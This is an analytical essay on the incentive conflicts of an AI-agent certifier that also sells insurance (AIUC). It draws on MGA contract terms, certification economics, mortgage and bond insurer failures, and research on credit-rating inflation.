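The MGA's contract with its carrier can correct much of this incentive conflict. The break-even points below use the same fee, premium and commission as before. An "own stake" is the share of underwriting profit the MGA receives and the share of any loss it pays from its own money.

| Term | MGA gains by passing the agent until L exceeds |
|---|---|
| 20 percent profit commission | $720,000, if the rest of the book is profitable enough |
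| 20 percent own stake | $720,000, even in a bad year |
| 50 percent own stake | $390,000 |
| 100 percent own stake | $280,000 |
| 20 percent own stake, with a 50 percent chance of having to return the fee and commission | $445,000 |
| 20 percent own stake, with certain return of the fee and commission | $170,000 |

Retaining a share of the risk removes the floor on the MGA's payoff. In the disaster example, an MGA with a 50 percent stake would owe about $5 million if the claim arrived, and on average it would lose $55,000 by passing the agent. The stake keeps the MGA strict only if it can pay its share. A start-up with $1 million in capital couldn't cover a $5 million loss, so the carrier would need collateral.

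Clark describes a smaller version called a loss corridor, in which the party that passed on the risk takes some of it back. In Clark's example, that party takes back 75 percent of the claims that fall between 80 and 90 percent of premium. If a year's claims equal the whole premium, the reinsurer pays 92.5 percent of them. The reinsurer bears all claims beyond 90 percent, so a corridor gives it little protection against disasters.

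Deferring profit-based pay allows time for slow claims to emerge. Maryland requires this for managing general agents (MGAs) that can influence their own reported profits, for example by setting aside too little for future claims. According to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Managing General Agent Contract Checklist*, such an MGA can't receive its share until one year after the profits are earned on property insurance, or five years on casualty insurance, which includes liability cover. The insurer must also verify the profits before the MGA is paid.

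Deferring only the profit share makes it count for less against the fee and commission the MGA already has, because a payment five years away is worth less today. At a 10 percent discount rate, the break-even point rises to about $1.06 million. Deferring the profit share is still better than paying it early and never correcting it, but it would be better to hold back some of the fee and ordinary commission too.

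A clawback goes furthest. If the MGA must return its fee and ordinary commission whenever an agent it passed turns out to have fallen short, that income is no longer guaranteed. With a 20 percent stake and certain repayment, the MGA stops at $170,000, the same point as the carrier.

Ordinary contracts already contain a partial version of such a clause. TWFG, a Texas agency, must compensate its carrier if it places insurance that their agreement doesn't authorize. An AI carrier could demand the same from a certifier that grants a certificate in breach of the standard. However, TWFG must also buy liability insurance for its own errors, with at least $5 million in cover and a deductible of at most $50,000. If a certifier could insure its mistakes on those terms, another insurer would pay most of the penalty.

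An MGA that handles claims could protect its pay by denying them, so the carrier or an outsider should decide when an agent fell short. Maryland requires carriers to inspect an MGA's underwriting and claims handling on site twice a year.

More liability for certifiers isn't always better, either. In Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston's model in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, raising it reduces outsiders' trust when organizations need a certificate at almost any price. Making the organizations liable for their own false statements increases trust, which is a reason to keep vendors of AI agents liable as well.

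### When the certifier asks for too much

A certifier that bears a large share of claims may also be too strict. Suppose that having a person approve every refund costs the vendor $100,000 a year and cuts expected claims by $60,000. If those claims cover all the harm, the safeguard isn't worth its cost. A certifier that bears all the claims would still save $60,000 by requiring it, since the vendor pays for it. With a 20 percent share, the certifier would save only $12,000.

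Vendors can resist excessive requirements if buyers accept another certificate, and Dattani's point that insurers grow by selling policies applies here too. The danger is greater once one certificate becomes a condition of doing business. Even then, harm that no policy covers may justify a requirement that looks excessive when judged by claims alone.

A certifier that sells insurance may also treat vendors differently depending on where they buy it. For a safe agent with $50,000 in expected claims, the MGA in the example earns $134,000 if it supplies both the certificate and the insurance, but only the $80,000 fee if a rival supplies the insurance. This gives it a reason to offer its own insurance customers faster service, or to make certification harder for the others.

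For an agent with expected claims above $320,000, the MGA does better by issuing the certificate and leaving the insurance to a rival. Carriers that trusted the certificate could then end up insuring the weakest certified agents. Nothing public suggests that AIUC does this, but a competing carrier would be wise to ask for the full test results before giving a discount for the certificate.

### How much an honest certifier reveals

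In a related problem, the certifier never lies but chooses how much to disclose. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100,000 to a buyer, and only the vendor knows how much. Without a certifier, every agent sells for the average of $50,000. Now a certifier offers a badge for just under $50,000 and tests nothing. If buyers assume that an agent without a badge is worthless, practically every vendor has to buy one. Agents with badges still sell for about $50,000, so buyers have learned almost nothing and the certifier has taken nearly all the money. *Informative Certification* (Celik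 and Strausz, 2026) uses a similar case as a benchmark and describes it as extracting money without creating any value.

This result requires the strong assumptions that there is only one certifier, quality is already fixed, and buyers care only about the average. *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission* (Quesada and Peyrache) attributes the lack of disclosure to buyers' indifference to risk. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that when vendors can choose how good to make their product, a certifier does raise quality, though not as far as full information would. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. AIUC's large buyers dislike risk and ask for the full report, so the extreme case describes its market poorly. But it does show that a badge can be very profitable without being informative,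 so AIUC's commercial success would be weak evidence that its certificate gives buyers much information.

The main model in Celik and Strausz is closer to the case of AI agents, because the seller is unsure of its own product's quality and testing produces new information. In this model, a seller's choice among a monopoly certifier's packages reveals everything the seller already knows, but the certifier supplies too little new test data. Sellers who are confident in their product gain most from an informative test, and they would skip the expensive package if the basic one included such a test. The certifier therefore limits testing in the basic package, even when testing costs it nothing.

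AIUC has considered something like an expensive package. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that the company was experimenting with certificates for a single deployment, such as one bank's voice agent tested with that bank's own policies and customers. He expected vendors to pay well for them because they help close a contract. These tests also cost more to run, so the higher price alone isn't evidence that AIUC holds anything back from its standard certificate.

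Certifiers often disclose less than they know. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) report in *Coarse Grades* that Underwriters Laboratories and similar bodies typically keep exact test results confidential. They also compare two American energy labels, a voluntary one that shows only that a product met a standard and a mandatory one that gives its actual energy use. There is a reasonable case for simple grades in a voluntary scheme, since companies with middling products may stay away if the certifier publishes exact scores.

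Changing who pays, or when, also has side effects. Charging the same fee for a pass and a fail makes refusal cheaper for the certifier, as in the $320,000 case above. But Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, found that a profit-maximizing certifier restricted to flat fees discloses less, because sellers of weak products won't pay the full price for a certificate that exposes them. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, argue that sellers should pay for certification because a certifier paid by buyers gains from keeping the market opaque.

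### When honesty survives a bribe

Strausz (2004) asked in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* when a certifier would turn down a bribe. In the model, sellers arrive one after another, each with one product whose quality ranges from 0 to 1. An honest certificate costs the seller p, and the test costs the certifier k. The certifier can instead skip the test and offer a perfect score for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality after the purchase, and they never trust the certifier again after one false certificate.

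The largest bribe that a seller would pay is 1 − p. It may be worth less to the certifier if it arrives indirectly, for example as extra consulting work, so Strausz multiplies it by a factor λ (lambda) of at most 1. The certifier's expected profit from each future seller is (1 − 2p)(p − k), because only sellers with a quality above 2p find an honest certificate worth buying. If δ (delta) is the value today of a dollar earned from the next seller, honesty survives when:

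δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2p)(p − k) ≥ λ(1 − p)

The left side is the future income the certifier would lose, and the right side is the bribe. If testing is free and the bribe is worth as much to the certifier as it costs the seller, a monopoly certifier would normally charge 0.25. It then stays honest only if a dollar from the next seller is worth at least 86 cents to it today. If the bribe is worth only half its cost, 75 cents is enough.

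Honest certification may therefore need high prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would otherwise charge. It also favours large certifiers, because a certifier that expects more customers has more to lose. In this model, price competition leaves only one certifier in the market. Lizzeri views competition more favourably because he assumes certifiers are honest and studies how much they disclose, whereas Strausz assumes full disclosure and studies whether the certifier stays honest. A second AI certifier could therefore push AIUC to publish more, but it could also take some of AIUC's future customers and so make it harder for AIUC to refuse certification to those that remain.

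Strausz's argument also supports bundling in theory. After the accounting firm Andersen approved false accounts for Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting. Strausz warned that this could make capture more likely, because auditors would have less future income to lose. Insurance commissions could likewise give an AI certifier more reason to protect its reputation. But Strausz notes that Andersen allegedly received lucrative side business in return for its favourable audits. An insurance sale that depends on the certificate can reward leniency in the same way. Insurance income encourages honesty only if the certifier risks losing more income from other customers than it gains by passing this one.

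The model depends heavily on buyers catching every false certificate. False certificates for AI agents can be hard to spot, because a weak agent can run for a year without a claim and a sound one can fail through bad luck. If buyers caught only half of the false certificates, then by the same reasoning a dollar from the next seller would have to be worth 92 cents instead of 86. If they caught one in ten, it would have to be worth 98 cents. AIUC could improve the odds of detection by publishing the claims record of certified agents, without changing who pays it.

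## Insurers that carried losses and still relaxed their standards

Kvist argued that a share in losses keeps AIUC from lowering its standards. Carriers have a much bigger stake than any MGA, because they pay the claims. Yet American mortgage, bond and liability insurers have all lowered their standards under heavy competition, so a stake in losses is not enough to prevent a race to the bottom.

### Mortgage insurers in the housing boom

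Americans who put down less than 20 percent on a house often have to pay for private mortgage insurance, which compensates the loan's holder if the borrower defaults. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy and guarantee mortgages, could buy such a loan only if it had this insurance or similar private protection. Congress wanted someone with private money at risk to restrain the two companies, because investors assumed that the government would rescue them. The insurers usually covered the first 20 to 30 percent of the loan, and they advertised themselves as a "second set of eyes".

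In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Bhutta and Keys (2018) examined how well the insurers did this job. They combined lenders' reports on most American home loans with the insurers' records of applications, including refusals, and with data on credit scores, down payments and missed payments. This let them compare where the insurers expanded with what the insurers knew about the risk.

The insurers' consultants had ranked cities by the risk of falling house prices, and the rankings proved accurate. In autumn 2006 the chief risk officer of one insurer wrote that there was "no longer any doubt" that the market was cooling. Yet in 2007 the industry sold almost 50 percent more policies on home purchases than in 2006, and sales grew faster in the cities with the worst risk scores. Policies for borrowers with credit scores below 680 and down payments of 5 percent or less nearly doubled. Premium rates had hardly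 changed since 1996.

The insurers had also largely stopped checking. They refused more than 10 percent of applications in 1996 but less than 3 percent by the mid-2000s. By 2003, lenders were approving most new policies on the insurers' behalf. MGIC, one of the largest insurers, automatically covered loans that Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software accepted, even if the loans fell outside MGIC's own published guidelines. A summary of its general counsel's testimony gives the company's view as "if it is good for them, it is good for us". Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were therefore relying on a second check that often just repeated the result of their own.

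In 2008 the industry's losses were more than twice its premiums. Three of the eight insurers failed and couldn't pay their claims in full. Others survived partly because regulators were lenient and partly because they rescinded policies after borrowers defaulted, which let them refuse 20 to 25 percent of claims.

Bhutta and Keys blame moral hazard, but here the insurer is the careless party. It collects premiums now and pays claims later, and its owners can't lose more than the capital they have left in the company. In their model, B is the amount of lending, σ (sigma) the share that is insured, W the insurer's capital and φ (phi) the chance of a bust in which borrowers default. The insurer breaks even on a premium, per dollar lent, of:

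m = φ × min(σB, W) / ((1 − φ)B)

An insurer with too little capital to cover its claims can charge less than one that can pay in full, and take its business, unless someone cares whether the insurer can pay. For example, if a quarter of $100 million in loans is insured and there is a one-in-ten chance of a bust, an insurer that can pay the full $25 million needs about $2.8 million in premiums to break even. An insurer with only $5 million needs about $560,000, a fifth as much, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest.

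Few people had much reason to check whether mortgage insurers could pay their claims. The lender chose the insurer and the borrower paid the premium, but neither lost much if the insurer failed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could lose money, but their implicit government backing gave them little reason to worry. State regulators allowed insurers $25 of exposure for every dollar of capital. They also wanted insurers to hold half of their premiums in reserve for ten years where possible. Bhutta and Keys estimate that only about 18 percent of premiums went into reserves in 2006, while most of another 17 percent probably went to shareholders.

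Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the insurers' dominant customers, may instead have pushed them to relax their standards. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. About 90 percent of the growth in 2007 came from loans that the two companies bought, and growth was much weaker just above $417,000, the largest loan they could buy. Bhutta and Keys reply that refusals had also fallen for larger loans, and that insured loans above the limit went bad about as often as those below it. They also doubt that the insurers' managers were simply incompetent, since all the main insurers behaved alike and their own industry had forecast the trouble. The insurers seem to have been willing to take too much risk, but they took it on a large scale only where the buyers of the loans wanted it too.

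The state regulators' national association took a more favorable view, telling Congress that mortgage insurers had "largely managed" severe stress in the 1980s, the early 1990s and the housing crisis (NAIC, 2013). Five of the eight insurers survived the housing crisis, but a company that survives by rejecting a quarter of its claims hasn't given its customers what they paid for.

AI agent insurance has a similar split between the people who choose and the people who rely on the choice. The vendor picks the certifier and often the insurance, and cares about price and speed. The retailer that buys the agent relies on others' choices, as Fannie Mae did, but can't expect a government rescue. It therefore has more reason to ask who would pay a claim and whether they could afford to.

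### Bond insurers and the AAA rating

Bond insurers guarantee that investors will receive their interest on time and eventually get their money back. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond Insurers* (2008), the business started less than 40 years earlier with municipal bonds, which rarely default. The insurers' main asset was their own AAA credit rating. A town with a lower rating could buy insurance, sell its bonds as AAA and borrow more cheaply. State law restricted these companies to a single line of insurance, so people called them monolines.

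In the 1990s the bond insurers began to guarantee securities backed by pools of loans, and Ambac set up a division for them in 1993. *Bond insurance* (Parkinson, 2008), testimony from a Federal Reserve official, reports that the industry guaranteed more than $1 trillion of these securities by September 2007. They included about $125 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) that contained subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). A CDO pools debts and divides the income into slices, some of which absorb losses before others. The insurers typically guaranteed the slices that would lose money last.

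The insurers relied on ratings to judge these securities and also needed high ratings themselves. In *The State of the Bond Insurance Industry* (Buckley, 2008), Keith Buckley of the rating agency Fitch told Congress that Fitch calculated the capital an insurer needed for a AAA rating partly from the ratings of the bonds it insured. High ratings on CDOs therefore reduced the capital an insurer needed to keep its own AAA rating, which it then used to guarantee more CDOs. The insurers covered about 130 CDOs with subprime exposure, worth $114 billion, and all but one were AAA when issued. When Fitch reassessed them in late 2007, only 27 still deserved AAA, and 49 were below investment grade.

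Ambac lost $2.4 billion and MBIA lost $806.5 million in the third quarter of 2008, according to *Ambac and MBIA record heavy Q3 losses*. ISDA, the derivatives trade association, cited estimates of up to $21 billion in losses at two American companies that had relied on bond insurers. By 2010 Assured Guaranty was the only bond insurer left, according to Fortune's *RIP muni bond insurance* (2010).

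People disagree about how much of this was carelessness. Shareholders alleged in a complaint published by their law firm, Kaplan Fox (2008), that Ambac had secretly loosened its standards for short-term profit. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) concluded that Ambac and MBIA had trusted their own models and kept risks they thought were safe. The FCIC's account supports AIUC's argument no better than the shareholders' does, because having money at stake gives an insurer a reason to look for danger but doesn't help if its model can't detect it.

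The bond insurers also had their whole business at risk, as Kvist says AIUC does. New York's insurance superintendent told Congress that losing the AAA rating "essentially cripples" a bond insurer (Dinallo 2008, *Bond Insurance*). Ambac and MBIA therefore had strong reason to protect their ratings, but both lost them.

Assured Guaranty needed a AAA rating as badly as its rivals did, but it stayed out of the CDOs that ruined them. In *Monoline hangover* (Thornhill, 2008), its president, Michael Schozer, explained that these CDOs contained so much hidden leverage that a modest fall in the value of the mortgages could cause a huge loss, and that bond insurers were already highly leveraged. Assured never took one of these CDOs to its credit committee. Another insurer, FSA, also had minimal exposure, according to Buckley. A stake in losses can evidently make some firms cautious, but Assured's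 caution came from a decision to refuse all such CDOs, whatever their ratings.

The bond insurers' circular reliance on ratings could easily recur with AI certificates. AIUC advertises the backing of well-known insurers, and carriers use AIUC's tests to judge AI agents. A retailer could count this as two endorsements when both depend on the same tests. A carrier could fix that by testing a sample of certified agents itself.

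### Carriers that handed over the decision

The closest precedent for an MGA that also certifies is the failure of Transit Casualty in 1985. Transit had mainly insured commercial vehicles. In the 1980s it moved into large liability policies, including some for chemical companies and toxic waste sites, and sold them through a network of MGAs and about 1,000 subagents. In *Thrift Failures Provide Valuable Lessons*, Wolf (1989) told Congress on behalf of its audit office, the General Accounting Office, that Transit's premiums rose 182 percent between 1979 and 1984 and that its liquidators expected about $2 billion in losses.

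Transit's MGAs could choose customers, commit the company to policies, handle claims and arrange reinsurance, and they earned commission on the amount of business they wrote. A House subcommittee called this kind of arrangement "exceedingly dangerous". Transit did not properly review whom its MGAs insured or which reinsurers they used. Many of the reinsurers were financially weak, and others refused to pay because they thought the policies had been badly underwritten. GAO (1989) reported that one of the two failed companies it examined didn't know how many policies it had issued.

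The other company was Mission Insurance, which failed in 1987 with estimated losses of $1.5 billion. Mission specialized in workers' compensation until 1983, when it expanded into lines where it lacked experience. It also entered complicated reinsurance deals, which its receiver named as a main cause of the failure. In testimony, Wolf criticized the use of MGAs at Transit but not at Mission.

In February 1990 the House subcommittee published its findings on Mission, Transit and other insurers as *Failed Promises*. According to Redman and Scudellari's summary in *A New Look at Evaluating the Financial Condition*, the subcommittee found that the companies had delegated too much to managing general agents and brokers, charged too little, set aside too little for claims, grown too fast and relied too heavily on reinsurance. The subcommittee also blamed incompetent managers, some fraud and weak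 state regulators.

Slow claims made these mistakes much harder to catch. Premiums arrived immediately, while lawsuits over pollution or injuries could take years, so a reckless MGA looked successful at first. More than 15 years after Transit's insolvency, a judge raised the payout to its creditors to 60 cents on the dollar for companies and 70 cents for individuals, according to Insurance Journal's *Transit Casualty Co.’s “Titanic” Insolvency Teaches Many Lessons* (2001).

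AIUC's planned profit share improves on paying MGAs purely by volume. But Transit bore the losses on its policies and still didn't stop its agents. An AI carrier could make the same mistake, especially since many insurers know little about how their customers use AI. Claims may also be slow, except under parametric policies.

None of this shows that delegation usually ends badly. Wolf said that using MGAs was common and not necessarily harmful if the insurer had adequate controls. Redman and Scudellari also report an A.M. Best study of 302 insolvencies with identified causes, in which poor reserves and pricing accounted for 28 percent and rapid growth for 21 percent. The study had no separate category for delegation, which can contribute to both problems. Insurers now entrust MGAs with more than $100 billion in premiums a year, which would be hard to explain if most programmes lost money.

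Good programmes probably depend on the checks that Transit left out. Regulators adopted a model law on MGAs in September 1989, and states now require supervision such as Maryland's twice-yearly inspections. Technology can also help. The MGA Avoca Risk emphasizes real-time data and staying within the authority that carriers delegate (Davis, 2026, *MGA underwriting gets live carrier data and audit-ready guardrails*). Avoca is describing its own methods, so its claims record would be better evidence. Competition may also make carriers less demanding. Sellers (2026) reported in December, in *MGAs are in an expansion era*, that an executive at the insurer Sompo said abundant capacity had created an opening for MGAs.

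A more recent dispute in Florida concerns carriers that paid large fees to MGAs in the same corporate group. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Did Florida insurance companies rip off citizens*, a state report found that 53 insurers earned $61 million in net income while their affiliated MGAs reported $14 billion in income. The two figures may not be comparable, since the second could be income before costs. State officials never finished the report, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Report on MGAs Fell Through the Cracks, Commissioners Say* (2025). Still, an owner of both a carrier and an MGA can use fees to move money out of the carrier, which has to pay claims. AIUC's use of outside carriers should protect it from this problem.

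A stake can also shrink after people have learned to trust it. In the early 2000s, investors saw CDO managers' investment of their own money in their deals as a sign of quality. The FCIC found that the managers' investment per deal then declined. This weakened the assurance it gave investors. Anyone who relies on AIUC's share in losses should therefore check the size of that share every year.

### When one flaw causes many claims

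Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that premiums from customers without losses cover the claims of those who have them. Mortgage insurers spread their policies across the country, but house prices fell in many places at once. Bhutta and Keys concluded that these companies were in effect selling insurance against a national housing downturn. AI insurers could face the same problem if they cover hospitals, retailers and banks whose agents all use the same model.

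Such correlated losses threaten the insurer's solvency and can also remove its reason to be strict. Suppose an insurer has $30 million to pay claims and covers 100 agents for $1 million each. Each agent has a 5 percent chance of causing a full claim in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer would expect about $5 million in claims that year, and adding another equally risky agent would cost it $50,000 on average.

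Now suppose all the failures come from one flaw in a shared model, which causes losses once in 20 years. Expected claims are still $5 million a year, but they arrive as a single $100 million loss. The insurer runs out of money after 30 claims. Every agent beyond the thirtieth brings in a premium in the good years and costs the owners nothing extra in the bad one, because they have already lost everything they had in the insurer. The customers and the people their agents harmed bear the other $70 million.

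Dattani's plan to leave the risk with large, established insurers addresses part of this problem well. The bond insurers could sell only one kind of insurance, whereas a large carrier with other business would bear the cost of later claims as well as early ones. The plan works less well if a small or thinly funded carrier takes the risk, or if the carrier passes most of it to reinsurers that can't pay.

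Even a well-funded carrier needs to know how many of its policies depend on the same model, which testing one agent at a time won't reveal. Mortgage insurers made a similar mistake with shared risk when they priced loans mainly by down payment and charged nothing extra in cities where they expected house prices to fall. Certification might even make losses more correlated. If AIUC recommends the same filter to every vendor, an attack that defeats it could work on all of them.

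AIUC could help by recording the model and main safeguards behind each certified agent and giving carriers the totals. A carrier could then limit how much cover it sells on agents that share a model, much as Assured limited its exposure by refusing CDOs. The carrier would have to set that limit itself, because an MGA that earns commission on every policy would lose income each time the limit blocked a sale.

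## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The scale that S&P and Fitch use runs from AAA down to D, for default, and each step is called a notch. Grades of BBB− and above count as investment grade, and many pension funds and insurers are not allowed to buy anything lower. In this market, the issuer of the debt pays for the rating, and Zeltser had that arrangement in mind when he criticized AIUC-1. Economists have studied it closely and have good measurements of what happens when a grader depends on fees from the companies it grades.

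### How issuers came to pay

Rating agencies first sold their ratings to investors, who could easily pass them on to people who hadn't paid. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the observation that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. The change benefited the public, because small investors who could not afford a subscription could now see the same ratings as a bank.

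An issuer wants a high rating because it lowers the interest the issuer pays. But in the American corporate bond market, an issuer can do little about a low rating, because Moody's and S&P rate practically every taxable corporate bond sold to the public, using published accounts if the issuer won't pay.

Issuers have much more power over ratings of structured products, such as the CDOs that ruined several bond insurers. An agency can't rate a pool of debts without data from the bank that put it together. According to *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009), banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. If the bank and the agency still disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

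This is certifier shopping, which means choosing the grader expected to give the best result. It can inflate grades even if every grader is honest. Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a product one notch too high or one notch too low. A single agency's grade is right on average, but if the issuer asks two agencies and publishes only the better grade, the published grade is half a notch too high on average. With three agencies, it is three-quarters of a notch too high. Agencies make bigger errors on complicated products, so issuers of those products gain more from shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) reached this conclusion in a formal model, which Becker and Milbourn summarize.

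The effect can be larger when the result is pass or fail. If three honest certifiers would each mistakenly pass a weak AI agent 20 percent of the time, a vendor that tries all three has a 49 percent chance of getting a certificate. Buyers should therefore ask whether the vendor has applied to other certifiers.

### S&P before and after it charged issuers

For the four years before July 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds to isolate the effect of who pays. During those years, Moody's gave higher grades than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. An improvement in the bonds' quality can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's grades too.

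The sample covered bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, and S&P raised its ratings by an average of about a fifth of a category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which is hard to explain unless fees influenced its ratings.

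*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reaches a more favorable conclusion about the same episode. It found that once agencies charged issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that investors paid. Better information is a plausible reason, since Becker and Milbourn note that agencies consider a company's private information only if the company pays them. Both findings could be right, because an agency may learn more about every borrower and still inflate ratings for the ones that pay most. Access to information matters even more for AI agents, because nobody can examine an agent's code, logs and permissions without the vendor's cooperation.

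Charging investors also creates a conflict of interest, because investors who already own a bond don't want it downgraded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings are biased in favor of clients' positions, although the bias is smaller when the rated company has sophisticated investors. Similarly, a retailer that already uses an AI agent might not want a strict certifier.

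### Competition from Fitch, and from S&P

A paying client has more influence over a grader if it can take its business elsewhere. Fitch was a small rating agency until it grew through a series of mergers. In the median industry, it issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 percent in transport. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P reacted to a stronger rival.

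The two older agencies gave higher grades where Fitch had gained more market share. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, about one company in five moved up a notch, or one in nine after Becker and Milbourn controlled for each company's finances and fixed characteristics. S&P's grades also became worse at predicting default. Companies below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

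Fitch didn't choose its industries at random, so other differences between industries might explain the result. Becker and Milbourn found that defaults weren't simply harder to predict where Fitch expanded, since accounting figures predicted them just as well there. Ratings shopping can't explain the result either, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every bond that Fitch did. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Whether Fitch's growth did harm is therefore still disputed.

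S&P entered the market for insurance company ratings in the late 1980s and was stricter than A.M. Best, which had dominated it for decades. S&P fully rated 25 property and liability insurers in 1992 and more than 250 by the end of the decade. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, used public data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year. They found that an insurer had to be safer to get a given grade from S&P than to get the equivalent from A.M. Best.

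Their explanation starts with insurers that already had a grade from A.M. Best. Each grade covered a range of quality, so the soundest insurers in it looked no better than the weakest. The soundest would pay for a second rating only if it set them apart, which a lenient rating couldn't do. A.M. Best responded to S&P by disclosing more information. Moody's chief executive told American regulators in 2002 that new agencies tend to compete by offering higher ratings. Moody's had an obvious interest in keeping rivals out, and S&P's entry is a good counterexample to that claim.

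Competition seems to raise standards when customers reward proof of above-average quality, and to lower them when an issuer only needs to meet a fixed minimum. AIUC-1 has a single pass mark, so a rival could sell a stricter certificate to the best certified vendors, or offer an easier test. Which of the two succeeds will depend largely on how much more buyers will pay for an agent that did well in testing.

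### Discretion in mortgage-linked securities

An agency can also be generous by overriding its own calculations. Griffin and Tang obtained one major agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared how much of each CDO qualified for AAA under the agency's model with how much the agency actually rated AAA.

The agency approved a larger AAA share than its model supported for 84 percent of CDOs. On average, it labelled an extra 12.1 percent of the CDO as AAA. The additions were largest for the weakest CDOs. In the fifth with the lowest AAA shares under the model, the model's figure was 42.6 percent and the agency approved 69.4 percent. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing.

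The adjustments weren't necessarily wrong, since good judgement can improve on a model. But the experience of the CDO's manager and protections such as insurance didn't explain them, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Griffin and Tang (2012) report the same pattern in the published version. Only 1.4 percent of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007 met the agency's own limit on the default probability of AAA securities. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and this limit, the average AAA slice would have been rated BBB.

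They did not observe why the agency made each adjustment. Pressure from a rival is one likely reason, because *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies adjusted their results upwards when their competitor used more lenient assumptions. It also found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If banks had merely been picking the more lenient agency, slices rated AAA by both should have defaulted less often.

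*The Credit Rating Crisis* found evidence closer to ordinary ratings shopping. In its sample of CDOs backed by mortgages and similar debts, slices with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. The two papers measured different outcomes, and banks could have shopped for ratings on some deals while agencies matched each other's leniency on others. Either way, an investor couldn't safely treat a second AAA as independent confirmation.

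AIUC has similar room for judgement when it decides whether an agent's test results justify certification. It could record its reasons each time it certifies an agent despite a poor result, and share these records with carriers. The carriers could then check whether those agents cause more claims, much as Griffin and Tang checked downgrades.

### Side business with the same client

*Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) comes closest to measuring bundled assurance, because it covers Indian rating agencies that sold other services to the companies they rated. In May 2010 India's securities regulator ordered rating agencies to publish how much of each client's payments went to services other than ratings, such as advice on managing risk. The study combined these disclosures with ratings from 2010 to 2015 for 7,083 companies, of which 473 bought other services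 from a rating agency at some point.

Consulting clients had ratings about three notches higher than other companies in the same industries. Most of that gap exists because strong companies buy more consulting. Clients made up 31 percent of the AAA observations but less than 1 percent of those below investment grade. Baghai and Becker therefore compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. If a company bought consulting from CRISIL, which S&P's parent company controls, but not from ICRA, which is half-owned by Moody's, the company's own finances can't explain a higher rating from CRISIL than from ICRA. The comparison also adjusted for some agencies rating all companies higher.

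On average, an agency with a consulting contract rated the company 0.3 notches higher than agencies without one. The difference was greater near cutoffs that limit who can buy a company's bonds. Indian pension insurers can't buy corporate bonds rated below AA−, and mutual funds can't buy those rated below BBB−. Among companies near one of these cutoffs whose agencies disagreed, the agency with the contract gave a rating about one notch higher. Baghai and Becker warn that selecting companies by their ratings could distort this estimate. The one-notch estimate may still be the better guide to AI certificates, because an agent either passes or fails.

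Companies that paid more for consulting got higher grades. Baghai and Becker say a full notch corresponds to fees of roughly 2.6 million rupees ($38,000), but their estimates imply a much higher figure. They measured consulting income as the logarithm of one plus the fee in millions of rupees, and found that each additional unit was associated with a grade about 0.4 notches higher. A full notch therefore corresponds to 2.5 units, or about 11 million rupees ($160,000). At the median fee of 0.52 million rupees, the advantage is only about 0.17 notches. They stress that they have no evidence that any company paid for a grade.

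Consulting clients defaulted more often than other companies with the same grade, by about one percentage point in the following year, when the average default rate was 3.8 percent. Below investment grade the gap was about 12 points, but that figure is based on fewer than 50 observations of consulting clients. These results are evidence against two good reasons the agencies could have had for the higher grades, that an agency learned about hidden strengths while advising a company or that its advice made the company safer. In either case, consulting clients should have defaulted no more often than those other companies.

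Baghai and Becker can't tell whether rating agencies favored their clients or clients learned how to get a good rating from the agency's model. The same doubt applies when AIUC has helped a vendor before a retest. Test results can't always show whether the vendor made its agent safer or only learned how to pass, but insurance claims eventually could.

Another possibility is that companies give consulting work to whichever agency already rates them most generously. Comparing agencies in the same year doesn't rule this out. This explanation would hardly reassure investors, though, because agencies would soon notice that generous ratings bring in consulting contracts.

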